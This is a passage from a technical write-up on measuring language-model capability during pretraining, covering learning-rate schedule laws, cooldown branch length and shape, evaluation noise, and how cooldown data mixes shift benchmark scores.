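$S_W$ is the summed rate during warmup and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the rate contributes in proportion to its size, and its contribution grows as training continues. They fitted both laws on constant, cosine and two-stage schedules, then predicted the loss on held-out schedules, including WSD and runs three times as long.

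| Model size | Mean absolute error, Tissue and colleagues | Mean absolute error, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The newer law was better at all three sizes, but it has seven constants to fit, compared with the older law's four. Changing only the random seed of a run moved the loss by about 0.001, so chance does not explain all of either law's error. Luo and colleagues saw small deviations in long runs and at high peak rates. The deviations in long runs matter because forecasts are most useful for runs much longer than any of these.

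Both formulas began as descriptions of measured curves. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, instead started from a simple linear model whose loss they could calculate exactly. That loss depends on the summed learning rate and on the ratio of batch size to learning rate, which controls how much noise enters per unit of progress. They fitted the resulting formula to losses from a run that cut the learning rate in steps, and it accurately predicted the losses of a WSD run without refitting. Schedules with the same ratio at every point gave nearly the same loss, whether the batch size grew or the learning rate fell. The tests used GPT-style models of 124 and 300 million parameters trained with plain SGD, so they don't establish that the formula works for Adam.

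In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) replaced the compact formula with a language model that predicts a run's final loss from a description of the run, including its optimizer, batch size, learning-rate schedule and final rate. They trained it on more than 3,000 public training logs of models below 430 million parameters. On larger models, in runs using up to ten times more computation, its error was 20 to 40% lower than that of the Chinchilla law, which considers only model size and the amount of data. They don't expect it to extrapolate to a completely new architecture or dataset without further training, which limits its use for a frontier developer. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) still uses a formula, adding the $S_2$ term to a law for models trained on text and images.

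### Predicting loss is not predicting a task score

All these laws predict loss, which is an average over every token in a large body of text. Very few of those tokens involve exploiting software. Two models with the same loss can have different skills, and a model can gain a dangerous skill while its average loss barely changes.

Tests that count only complete solutions can also hide improvement. On the same task of 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.003% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 0.6%. Both would probably score zero on a test of 100 such problems, even though the second makes half as many mistakes per step. A developer who fitted a curve to those two scores would predict another zero, but a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would score about 37%.

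In this case the skill improved steadily and only the score jumped, so a finer measurement could have given warning. Instead of counting correct answers, developers can measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared accuracy with bits per byte, a probability-based measure, in models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Bits per byte generally gave smoother trends, while accuracy on single tasks varied considerably between checkpoints. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found such fluctuations even on individual questions. Two branches are therefore a poor basis for judging a trend in accuracy, and a jump between them may be partly due to chance.

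*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) goes further by searching for measurements that change predictably. Using early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, it tested which candidate measurements could be extrapolated from the first half of those checkpoints to the second. It then extrapolated the best one to about four times the computation for six reasoning benchmarks. This is closer to what a safety forecast requires than a prediction of loss. But the method chooses a measurement because it has behaved predictably so far. If the model learns a new way of solving a problem late in training, the probability of each step may jump, and neither a smoother measurement nor a longer series of branches would have predicted the jump.

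### When raw checkpoints are enough

Developers often only need to know which of two training setups is better. If a cooldown would lower the loss by about the same amount in both, they can compare the raw checkpoints and avoid spending compute on cooldown branches.

Topollai and Choromanska (2026) tested this in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, a study of warmup. They trained a 100-million-parameter model with different warmup lengths at six peak learning rates, and branched the runs at five points between 8,000 and 128,000 steps. Each branch lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 5,000 steps. Across the 128 completed branches, the warmup length that was best before the cooldown was still best afterwards in 22 of 30 cases, and 202 of 223 pairs (91%) kept the same order.

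When the raw losses ranked the warmups incorrectly, relying on them raised the loss after cooldown only slightly. At the worst of the five branching points, the warmup chosen from raw losses ended up 0.0016 above the best one on average, and the largest single gap was 0.0088. The errors occurred at intermediate branching points and higher peak learning rates, where the warmups that did best after cooldown were longer than those chosen from raw losses.

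The study compared only runs with the same peak learning rate, which probably helped. In the noisy quadratic, the excess loss from noise is proportional to the learning rate, so a cooldown can lower the loss about twice as much in a run at twice the rate. Raw checkpoints would make that run look worse than it is. Comparing runs with different batch sizes causes the same problem, because larger batches leave less noise for a cooldown to remove. The study also used one random seed per run and measured only validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training.

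In task scores as well, there is some evidence that a cooldown changes the size of a difference between models more than its direction. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models that had first trained on artificial data with models that had not. The artificial data helped in 11 of 12 pairs when the averages included checkpoints from the cooldown, and in 10 when they did not. Leaving those checkpoints out cut the average gain for the 500-million-parameter models by almost a quarter, from 0.83 to 0.64 points. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, the cooldown likewise did not change which of two model designs did better, but it brought their losses closer together.

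A safety limit is set on the score itself, and scores from raw checkpoints can put models in the right order while all being too low. Adding a fixed correction is unsafe even within one run, and it is no safer across models. Tissue and colleagues found that the loss removed by a cooldown grew with both the length of the run and the size of the model. Their extended formula multiplies $S_2$ by model size to the power 0.052, so the loss reduction from the same cooldown is about 13% larger in a model ten times the size. A correction measured on a small model would therefore be too small for a large one.

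Raw checkpoints are still worth testing between branches. Testing them requires no extra training, and if scores on a worrying task start to climb, the developer can cool down a copy earlier than planned.

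## How long the cooldown has to be

A cooldown that is too short leaves part of the model's capability hidden. One that is too long costs more compute and blurs the measurement, because the branch keeps learning from new text while it cools. To judge a given length, developers can calculate how much of the possible cooldown gain it delivers:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{S_{\text{branch}}(n)-S_{\text{main}}(n)}{S_{\text{ref}}(n)-S_{\text{main}}(n)}$$

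The numerator is the cooldown gain defined earlier, and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference branch with a long cooldown. All three models end at the same step $n$, so the reference branch has to start from an earlier point in the main run than the short-cooldown branch. The formula also works for loss, since both differences then change sign.

The token counts have to match, as an invented example shows. In the example, a main run scores 48 points at 800 billion tokens and gains one point every 50 billion, so it scores 49 at 850 billion and 52 at 1,000 billion. At any token count, a 200-billion-token cooldown adds 8 points to the constant-rate score, and a 50-billion-token cooldown adds 6. The short cooldown therefore closes 75% of the gap between the constant-rate score and the long cooldown's score.

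Now suppose a developer starts both cooldowns from the checkpoint at 800 billion tokens, which scores 48 points. The short branch ends at 850 billion with 55 points, and the long one ends at 1,000 billion with 60. The short cooldown seems to achieve 7 of the long one's 12 points of improvement, or 58%. But the long branch trained on 150 billion more tokens, which alone added 3 points. A fair test would start the long cooldown at 800 billion and the short one at 950 billion, so that both end at 1,000 billion.

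The formula overstates the share if a cooldown even longer than the reference would do better, and the share can exceed 100% if the reference is longer than the best length.

### From 2.5% to the whole run

Hu and colleagues tested cooldown lengths on MiniCPM's 36-million-parameter model, starting from checkpoints at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter (about 1.4, 2.2 and 2.9 billion tokens). From all three, a cooldown of 10% of the tokens was enough to reach the best loss, but 2.5% was too short. Longer cooldowns also trained on more text, since they started from the same checkpoints as the shorter ones. The extra text probably explains only a small part of the difference in loss, because loss falls slowly when the learning rate is constant.

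Hägele and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed and varied the share spent cooling down. In a 124-million-parameter model, the loss dropped below that of a cosine schedule once the cooldown took between 10% and 20% of the run, and the gains levelled off at around 20%. In a 210-million-parameter model, perplexity fell and then rose as the cooldown got longer, tracing roughly a parabola. When they trained the 210-million-parameter model for 200,000 steps, about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of 10,000 steps (5% of the run) almost matched cosine.

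That last result doesn't show that a 5% cooldown closes the whole gap, because cosine is easier to match than a 20% cooldown, which had beaten cosine in the shorter runs.

Longer cooldowns did better in other experiments. Liu and colleagues' 2-trillion-token proxy runs for LLM-jp-4 kept improving as the cooldown got longer, over the whole range tested. *Straight to Zero* compared a 22.5% cooldown with a linear decay over the whole run, in a 610-million-parameter model trained on 48.5 billion tokens. With the best peak learning rate for each, the full-length decay ended with 0.84% lower loss. The open-model project Marin reported similar results in *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)*, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. At a peak learning rate of $8\times10^{-3}$, longer decays did better, and linear and cosine decay over the whole run beat a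 constant phase followed by a cooldown.

The peak learning rate explains much of this disagreement. Schaipp and colleagues calculated their convex bound for every cooldown length. When they tuned the peak rate for each length, the best cooldown took up the whole run. With a fixed peak rate, the best cooldown could be much shorter, unless the rate was high, in which case longer was always better. Marin's high-rate runs fit this pattern. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) proves that pure linear decay is also the best WSD schedule for a simple linear model when the peak rate is tuned.

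A cooldown branch inherits its peak rate from the main run, so the fixed-rate result is the relevant one. A cooldown length copied from a project with a different peak rate may also be wrong. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* estimates that the best cooldown share grows with the peak rate to the power 0.71 in dense models and 1.06 in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Doubling the peak rate would therefore call for a cooldown about 1.6 times as long in dense models and 2.1 times as long in mixture-of-experts models.

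### A share of the run or a number of steps

Branches have to get longer as training continues if a cooldown needs a fixed share of the run, but if a fixed number of steps is enough, late branches use little compute relative to the run.

The loss formula of Tissue and colleagues describes the trade-off. A longer cooldown gives the model more time to benefit from the lower rate (a larger $S_2$), but it also reduces the summed learning rate $S_1$. For the 60,000-step run worked through earlier, the formula gives these losses after linear cooldowns of different lengths:

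| Cooldown steps | Share of the run | Predicted loss | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.737 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 2.5% | 2.698 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 2.683 | 79% |
| 6,000 | 10% | 2.672 | 95% |
| 12,000 | 20% | 2.669 | 100% (reference) |
| 30,000 | 50% | 2.677 | 88% |

These values agree with what Hu and Hägele found in small models. A cooldown of 2.5% is clearly too short, 10% gives nearly all of the benefit, and around 20% changing the length makes little difference.

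For a run ten times as long, the same formula gives a best cooldown of about 73,000 steps, which is six times as many as before but only 12% of the run. A cooldown of 12,000 steps, or 2% of the run, would still close 94% of the gap. So the best length grows with the run, but the length needed to close most of the gap hardly changes. This would explain why 5% was almost enough in the 200,000-step run.

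The calculation extrapolates far beyond the runs the formula is based on. The formula also favours short cooldowns, because the benefit of each learning-rate cut arrives within a few thousand steps in it. Luo and colleagues measured a slower response, and at that rate a short cooldown would close less of the gap.

*Scaling and Transferability* supports a fixed number of steps even more strongly. For a mixture-of-experts model with one billion active parameters, it reports that the best share falls almost in proportion to the total number of steps $T$:

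$$R_{\text{opt}}\approx 5.987\times10^{5}\;T^{-0.946}.$$

The predicted best cooldown is 35% of a run of 30,000 steps, 11% of 100,000 and 4% of 300,000, or between 10,000 and 12,000 steps in each case. These predictions come from a loss formula fitted to the curves, and the cooldowns in those training runs all took 10% of the steps. Nobody trained the model at each of the predicted lengths to check.

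Theory suggests a compromise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, worked out the best schedule for kernel regression, a simplified setting in which a linear model learns from a fixed set of features. A number $s$ describes how easy the task is, and $q$ describes how quickly the features become less important. On easy tasks, with $s>1-1/q$, the learning rate should fall from the start. On hard tasks, it should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and then fall over a share of roughly

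$$r \propto N^{-\frac{(1-1/q)-s}{2-1/q}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of steps. With $q=2$ and $s=0.25$, for example, the exponent is $-1/6$. In a run ten times as long, the share would shrink by about a third, and the number of cooldown steps would still rise almost sevenfold. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) likewise concludes that the cooldown can grow more slowly than the amount of data. The exponent in this theory always lies between 0 and $-1/2$, so the $-0.946$ estimated for the mixture-of-experts model is too steep to fit it.

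The necessary cooldown length affects how to read the three LLM-jp-4 branches. Each cooled down for 100,000 steps, which was 10% of the first branch's training but only 3.3% of the third's. If the necessary length grows with the run, the third branch got less of the possible benefit from its cooldown than the first, and the series slightly understates how much the model improved. The error may well be small with a cooldown this long, but LLM-jp's own proxy runs had not reached a plateau.

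A cooldown length given in steps is ambiguous, because steps can process very different amounts of text. *Scaling and Transferability* finds that loss follows the number of steps once batches are large enough. Liu and colleagues instead matched the number of tokens. In the first phase, their mixture-of-experts model used batches twice as large as the dense model's and cooled down for half as many steps, so both cooldowns used about 210 billion tokens. Developers who increase the batch size during a run will have to choose whether to hold steps or tokens constant.

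### The shape of the fall

Cooldowns of the same length can also give different results if the learning rate falls along different curves. Hägele and colleagues compared five curves and got the lowest loss from one-minus-square-root. The curves ranked in the same order at a second peak learning rate and with a 10% cooldown instead of 20%. The advantage of one-minus-square-root over a straight line grew with the length of the run. When the researchers replaced the square root with smaller powers, only the two steepest curves, with exponents of 0.1 and 0.2, were noticeably worse.

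Dremov and colleagues looked for the reason in a 210-million-parameter model trained on 3.4 billion tokens, the last 20% of the steps being cooldown. For each shape, they cooled down several copies of one checkpoint on the same text in different orders. They also made a better reference model, $m^*$, by averaging the weights of nine models that had cooled down for much longer. Writing $m_i$ for the model from the $i$-th order and $\bar m$ for the average of those models' weights, they split the extra loss into two parts:

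$$\operatorname{mean}_i L(m_i)-L(m^*)=\underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i L(m_i)-L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Shapes that kept the rate high for longer had less bias, because the models moved further towards a good solution, but more variance, because the order of the text pushed them in different directions. Shapes that dropped early had more bias and less variance. The total of bias and variance was lowest for one-minus-square-root and for a "lowered linear" shape, which cuts the rate to 70% of its peak at once and then follows a straight line to zero. Lowered linear did slightly better, so the square root isn't special. The two shapes have almost the same summed learning rate, at 33% and 35% of what a constant rate would give, compared with 50% for an ordinary linear cooldown.

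Li and colleagues also find that the exact shape of the cooldown often matters little, provided the learning rate approaches zero fast enough at the end. A one-minus-square-root cooldown is almost a straight line near its end, so in their theory it and a linear cooldown improve at the same pace as runs get longer, and any difference between them would be a constant factor.

### The final rate and the optimizer

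Many developers stop the decay at 10% of the peak rate. *Straight to Zero* compared this with decay to zero in more than a hundred combinations of model, data and peak rate, always decaying over the whole run. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reached a best loss of 2.571 with linear decay to zero and 2.591 with linear decay to 10%. The advantage of decaying to zero was larger with more training and with smaller batches, as expected if the low rate mainly removes noise. With 2 tokens per parameter, decaying to zero was worse at every peak rate. Large models now train on far more tokens per parameter than that, so decaying to zero or close to it is a reasonable default for a branch.

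In LLM-jp's proxy runs, the final learning rate mattered less than the length of the cooldown, but the two settings interact. In the GPT-2 experiment in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws*, which used a cooldown of only 1,000 steps, a small positive final rate did better than zero.

Optimizer settings can matter as much as the shape of the cooldown. AdamW's $\beta_2$ controls how far back its running average of squared gradients reaches. Half of the average comes from about the last 14 steps at the usual value of 0.95, and from about the last 69 at 0.99. Dremov and colleagues changed $\beta_2$ only during the cooldown and found that higher values consistently lowered the loss. When they also changed $\beta_1$, the equivalent setting for the gradients themselves, the worst shape with longer averages did about as well as the best shape with the usual ones. When the averages were too long, they barely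 updated during the cooldown and the benefit disappeared.

Liu and colleagues saw no consistent improvement in task scores when they raised $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.99 in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. They changed it for a whole cosine run, so this is not a direct test of changing it during the cooldown, but it suggests caution about applying the result to larger models. Every branch in a series needs the same settings, or a better optimizer setting could be mistaken for a more capable checkpoint.

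### Task scores do not simply follow loss

Dremov and colleagues measured only loss, as did most of the studies of cooldown length. Hägele and colleagues also tested a one-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, where the results were less consistent. During the cooldown, scores rose on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, but did not clearly improve on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

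Length made no visible difference to the average either. After 460 billion tokens, linear cooldowns of 5%, 10% and 20% scored 47.84, 47.98 and 47.92. The shortest took 11,000 steps, or about 23 billion tokens, and the longest took four times as many. A longer cooldown can therefore use a lot more compute without any measurable gain in scores. This doesn't contradict the steady improvement in LLM-jp's proxy runs, since the benchmarks and the range of lengths were different.

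In the same model after 100 billion tokens, a lower final learning rate seemed to improve the loss but worsen benchmark scores. Cosine decay to zero had lowered the loss in smaller models, but the one-billion-parameter model averaged 45.88 with decay to zero and 46.26 with decay to 10% of the peak rate. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a rate near zero makes the model stop improving too early.

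The evidence for that is weak. Cosine to zero scored higher on three of the eight benchmarks and lower on five. Nearly all of the overall difference comes from OpenBookQA, where it scored 1.6 points lower, and Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where it scored 1.3 points lower. OpenBookQA normally has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight questions. The differences vary so much across benchmarks that their average, 0.38 points, has a standard error of about 0.32. In the longer run of 460 billion tokens, cosine to zero had the highest average of the five schedules listed, at 48.03.

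*Straight to Zero* found that benchmark scores improved as loss fell. After 80 tokens per parameter, its 610-million-parameter model averaged 43.54% on a set of common benchmarks with decay to zero and 43.05% with decay to 10%. After 200 tokens per parameter, the averages were 45.00% and 43.46%. But these models scored between 23% and 25% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it could not have shown an improvement from any schedule.

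Scores on such tests are weak evidence of how a cooldown affects harder tasks in a capable model. In LLM-jp-4, scores rose most sharply on multi-step problems, so a developer who used short multiple-choice questions to choose the cooldown length could make it too short for the skills that matter most. It is safer to measure the share of the gap closed on the tasks of interest, or on similar tasks with more questions.

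### How many repeats a small difference needs

Two kinds of noise affect a branch's score. The order of the cooldown text changes the final model slightly, so a second cooldown from the same checkpoint with the text in a different order would give a different score. The benchmark is also only a sample of possible questions. A score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 questions and 5 points on 100. Hägele and colleagues cut their large benchmarks to 1,000 questions to save time, so a difference of a point or so on any one of them means very little.

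Repeating the cooldown reduces only the first kind of noise. If single cooldowns vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true difference between two recipes is $\delta$, then each recipe needs about

$$k \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

repeats for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ were half a point, a difference of two points would need one cooldown per recipe, a difference of one point would need four and a difference of half a point would need sixteen. Few developers would pay for sixteen cooldowns of a large model to settle half a point.

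Loss is far less noisy than the scores. Luo and colleagues saw it vary by about 0.001 between random seeds. With that much variation, two repeats would be enough to detect the 0.003 difference between a 10% and a 20% cooldown in the table above. This is a good reason to choose a cooldown recipe by its loss and then check the scores, even though the two can disagree.

Noise has an even larger effect on the share of the gap closed. In the invented example, the short cooldown gained 6 points out of 8. If each of the three scores had an independent standard error of half a point, the share would be 75%, give or take 8 percentage points. On a test where the long cooldown gained only one point, the error would be about 64 percentage points, which is too large for the share to be useful.

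All the branches can answer the same test questions, so those that are easy or hard for every branch cancel out in the comparison. The branches can also share the main run up to the point where each cooldown begins, which removes the noise of training from different random starting weights.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these results come from models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained on a few billion tokens. Hägele and colleagues also found that a cooldown matched a cosine schedule in an eight-billion-parameter model, but that run lasted only 20,000 steps and 12 billion tokens. *Scaling and Transferability* includes models of up to seven billion parameters. With the peak rate and number of steps held fixed, the best cooldown share was about the same across model sizes, but the wrong share did more harm in larger models.

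Of these comparisons, the LLM-jp-4 proxy runs are the closest to a modern pretraining run in number of tokens, and the longest cooldowns did best in them. The German and English model described earlier used a fifth of its tokens for the cooldown, but its developers chose that length for a final model, so it doesn't show how short a cooldown can be for a test.

The size of the gap, at least, may be predictable. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that generate text by repairing corrupted tokens, reports that cooling down improves loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. But Tissue and colleagues found that in ordinary language models the gap grows with model size and run length, so reusing an old reference value for the gap would make short cooldowns look more complete than they are.

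Developers can test the length on their own model. They pick a token count the main run has already passed and run two cooldowns that end there. One starts from an earlier checkpoint, and the other, half as long, starts from a later one. If the two score the same within the noise, the shorter length is probably enough for nearby branches. If the longer one scores clearly higher, the shorter branches understate the model's capability, and the longer one may too.

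## How the training data used in the cooldown changes the score

When developers lower the learning rate at the end of a training run, they usually also change the data from bulk web text to mathematics, code, textbooks or question-and-answer pairs. Together the two changes can raise a model's math scores by more than 30 points. Comparing scores before and after can't separate the effects of the lower rate, new skills learned from the data, and practice with test-style questions.

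### Three kinds of cooldown data

| Cooldown data | Question the branch's score answers |
|---|---|
| The main run's own mixture | How good would the base model be if pretraining ended here, with no new kind of data? |
| Selected text, such as research papers, textbooks, mathematics and code | How good would it be if the developer finished on its best text? |
| Instructions, worked solutions and reasoning traces | How good would it be if it also practised tasks, some of them perhaps like those on the test? |

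All three scores are estimates of how the model would perform if training finished now, but for different training recipes. A cooldown on the main run's data mix is best for tracking that run's progress. If the developer plans to finish on better data, a cooldown on selected text brings the branch closer to the final model. Many developers call a late stage of training on such data "mid-training" and combine it with the cooldown. Once a cooldown includes reasoning traces, which are written records of a model working through a problem before it answers, the line between pretraining and post-training is hard to draw.

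Even a cooldown on the main run's data mix can make a model more sensitive to formatting. Marin ran such cooldowns at regular intervals early in the training of an eight-billion-parameter model. Doubling the length of both the cooldowns and the intervals between them lowered the loss on text resembling the training data, but raised it on several other test sets, including posts from Reddit and Twitter. Some of those sets had a stray space at the end of each text, which the training data lacked. After the longer cooldown, the model gave that space a lower probability, so its loss rose for a reason unrelated to ability.

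### Two cooldowns from one MiniCPM checkpoint

Hu and colleagues tested how cooldown data affects the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model. They took a checkpoint from the constant-learning-rate phase and cooled down one copy on pretraining data alone and another on pretraining data mixed with selected text and fine-tuning data, including conversations, coding exercises, and school textbooks and questions. Both copies then received the same kind of fine-tuning, on 4 billion tokens.

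| Benchmark | Cooldown on pretraining data | Cooldown with selected and instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 40.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLU | 44.6 | 50.9 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python exercises) | 27.7 | 30.4 |

The learning rate fell in both copies, so it can't explain the 14.6-point difference on GSM8K. The second copy also saw more instruction data in total, but extra fine-tuning doesn't seem to replace having that data in the cooldown. After a plain cooldown of the 1.2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model, doubling the fine-tuning from 6 to 12 billion tokens raised the C-Eval score only from 40.9 to 41.2. With the same kinds of data in the cooldown and 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the score was 49.1.

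The large gain on GSM8K did not repeat in the smaller model, whose score fell from 34.2 to 31.8. The test has about 1,300 questions, so chance could explain a drop of that size but not the absence of a 15-point gain. The selected text and the instruction data were added to the mix together, so the results don't show which of them helped. The scores were also measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show how far apart the two base models were.

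### Using a cooldown to value a dataset

In a capability test, developers keep the cooldown data the same and vary the checkpoint. They can also cool down copies of one checkpoint on different datasets to measure how useful each dataset is.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested datasets with linear cooldowns of a half-trained model with eight billion parameters, each over 40 billion tokens. The default pretraining data made up 70% of the mix, and the dataset under test made up the other 30%, or 12 billion tokens. In Llama 3's full run of 15.6 trillion tokens, 12 billion would have been less than 0.1% of the data, and the effect would probably have been too small to see. For small datasets, Meta found this method more efficient than training several small models from scratch for each candidate and extrapolating from the results.

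Meta also cooled models down on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the improvements for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta concluded that its largest model could already reason and learn from examples in the prompt well enough that it didn't need practice on that kind of question.

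A ceiling effect may explain part of this. The large model scored 96.8% on GSM8K after post-training, so it may have had little room to improve even before post-training. It scored only 73.8% on MATH, where it had plenty of room to improve, so Meta's explanation is more convincing there. Meta excluded the training sets of common benchmarks from the data for its final cooldown to get a truer measure of what the models could do.

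In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used much shorter tests called microanneals, which the Allen Institute for AI had introduced with its earlier OLMo 2 models. A standard microanneal trains a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from the candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text while the learning rate falls. A control copy of the checkpoint gets 10 billion tokens of web text. Both copies train with a falling learning rate on the same number of tokens, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the candidate data.

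One candidate dataset was a set of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. Compared with the web-only control, it raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. In a 5-billion-token test, a set of reasoning traces raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5 but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7.

For the mathematics datasets, Ettinger and colleagues measured improvement from the checkpoint before the cooldown instead. The math data inherited from OLMo 2 raised GSM8K by 38.2 points. That figure includes any effect of the falling learning rate and the extra web text, so it probably overstates the value of the data and should not be compared with the gains over a web-only control.

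A microanneal can also be too short to show a dataset's value. Training on 5 billion tokens of rewritten Python code raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, while training on 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5. A longer cooldown on selected data also trains the model more on that data. The team therefore followed its microanneals with integration tests, which were full 100-billion-token cooldowns on candidate mixes. They also briefly fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains lasted.

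### One skill at the expense of another

Ettinger and colleagues ran the same test suite on several open models before and after the stage in which their developers changed the training data. The math column averages several math benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens in the stage | Math, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 50 billion | 12.7 → 40.4 | 59.8 → 63.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 100 billion | 33.2 → 51.6 | 72.3 → 75.5 |
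| Olmo 3 7B | 100 billion | 23.5 → 59.8 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 100 billion | 48.4 → 66.8 | 71.7 → 75.9 |
| Marin 8B | 1.3 trillion | 11.2 → 40.5 | 58.5 → 67.8 |
| Marin 32B | 1.1 trillion | 25.8 → 49.3 | 69.5 → 75.7 |

Math scores rose far more than MMLU scores in every model. A lower learning rate may help long calculations more than recall, but the cooldown mixes also contained a lot of mathematics. The Olmo 3 team showed how much the mix matters by running 100-billion-token cooldowns on two deliberately lopsided mixes.

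| Mix | Math | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, questions and instructions, without math, code or reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Math, code, reasoning traces and web text, without questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 |

If a developer had set a limit of 50 on the math score, one of these branches would be well under it and another well over. A report of a branch's score therefore has to include the data mix used in the cooldown.

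Some additions improve scores without a trade-off. When Ettinger and colleagues removed the instructions and reasoning traces from an intermediate mix and kept the total number of tokens the same, every average score fell, with math dropping from 48.7 to 43.1 and science multiple choice from 64.9 to 63.6. So data intended to prepare a model for post-training had already raised its scores as a base model.

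In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on computers connected over the internet, using about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text. They finished with 14.2 billion tokens of a new mix: roughly 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text, kept to limit forgetting. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while scores on four easier tests fell slightly, including HellaSwag from 81.4 to 80.6 and OpenBookQA from 44.4 to 44.0.

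The decline on OpenBookQA is about two questions, too few to mean anything by itself. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its decline is harder to dismiss. The gain on MMLU is far too large to be chance, and it probably comes more from the data than from the learning rate. During the main run, the learning rate had already fallen to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve, and Lidin and colleagues raised it again before the final drop. The earlier score should therefore already include most of the improvement that a cooldown normally brings.

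Selected data can also distort the trend across a series of branches. In both Olmo generations, the smaller model gained more in math than the larger one, and Llama 3's smaller model gained much more from the benchmark training sets. If weaker checkpoints of one run also gain more than stronger ones, selected data would raise the early branches' scores most. The series would show less improvement than the main run really made, and a forecast based on it would be too low. Branches that keep the main run's data mix avoid this problem.

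### Separating the learning rate from the data

Suppose a checkpoint scores 20% on a test and a branch cooled down on selected data scores 44%. The checkpoint may already have had the skill, hidden by the high learning rate. The selected data may instead have taught the model the skill, or only what the test's questions look like and how to lay out an answer.

Four copies of the checkpoint can separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the data. All four train for the same number of tokens:

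| | Main run's data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | $S_{00}$ | $S_{01}$ |
| Lowered learning rate | $S_{10}$ | $S_{11}$ |

The main run itself supplies $S_{00}$, so the developer has to train only three extra copies. The two copies on selected data should see the same text in the same order. The total difference then splits into three parts:

$$S_{11}-S_{00}=\underbrace{(S_{10}-S_{00})}_{\text{lower rate}}+\underbrace{(S_{01}-S_{00})}_{\text{selected data}}+\underbrace{(S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

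To continue the invented example, suppose $S_{00}=20$, $S_{10}=26$, $S_{01}=28$ and $S_{11}=44$. The lower rate alone adds 6 points, the selected data alone adds 8, and combining them adds a further 10. In a cooled-down model, the selected data adds $44-26=18$ points, more than twice the 8 it adds at the constant rate.

An interaction like this has at least two possible causes. The noise of a high learning rate may hide gains from the selected data, just as it hides the main run's progress. The interaction can also come from how the score is calculated. On the earlier task of 100 correct steps in a row, a model with a 2% chance of error at each step succeeds 13.3% of the time. If the lower rate and the selected data each cut the error by half a percentage point, either change alone raises the success rate to 22.1%, and both together raise it to 36.6%. The combined gain is 5.7 points larger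 than the sum of the separate gains, even though the effects on each step only add up. Repeating the calculation with the log probability of the correct answer largely removes this artefact.

The interaction can also be negative, because selected text that arrives at the very end of a cooldown can't teach much.

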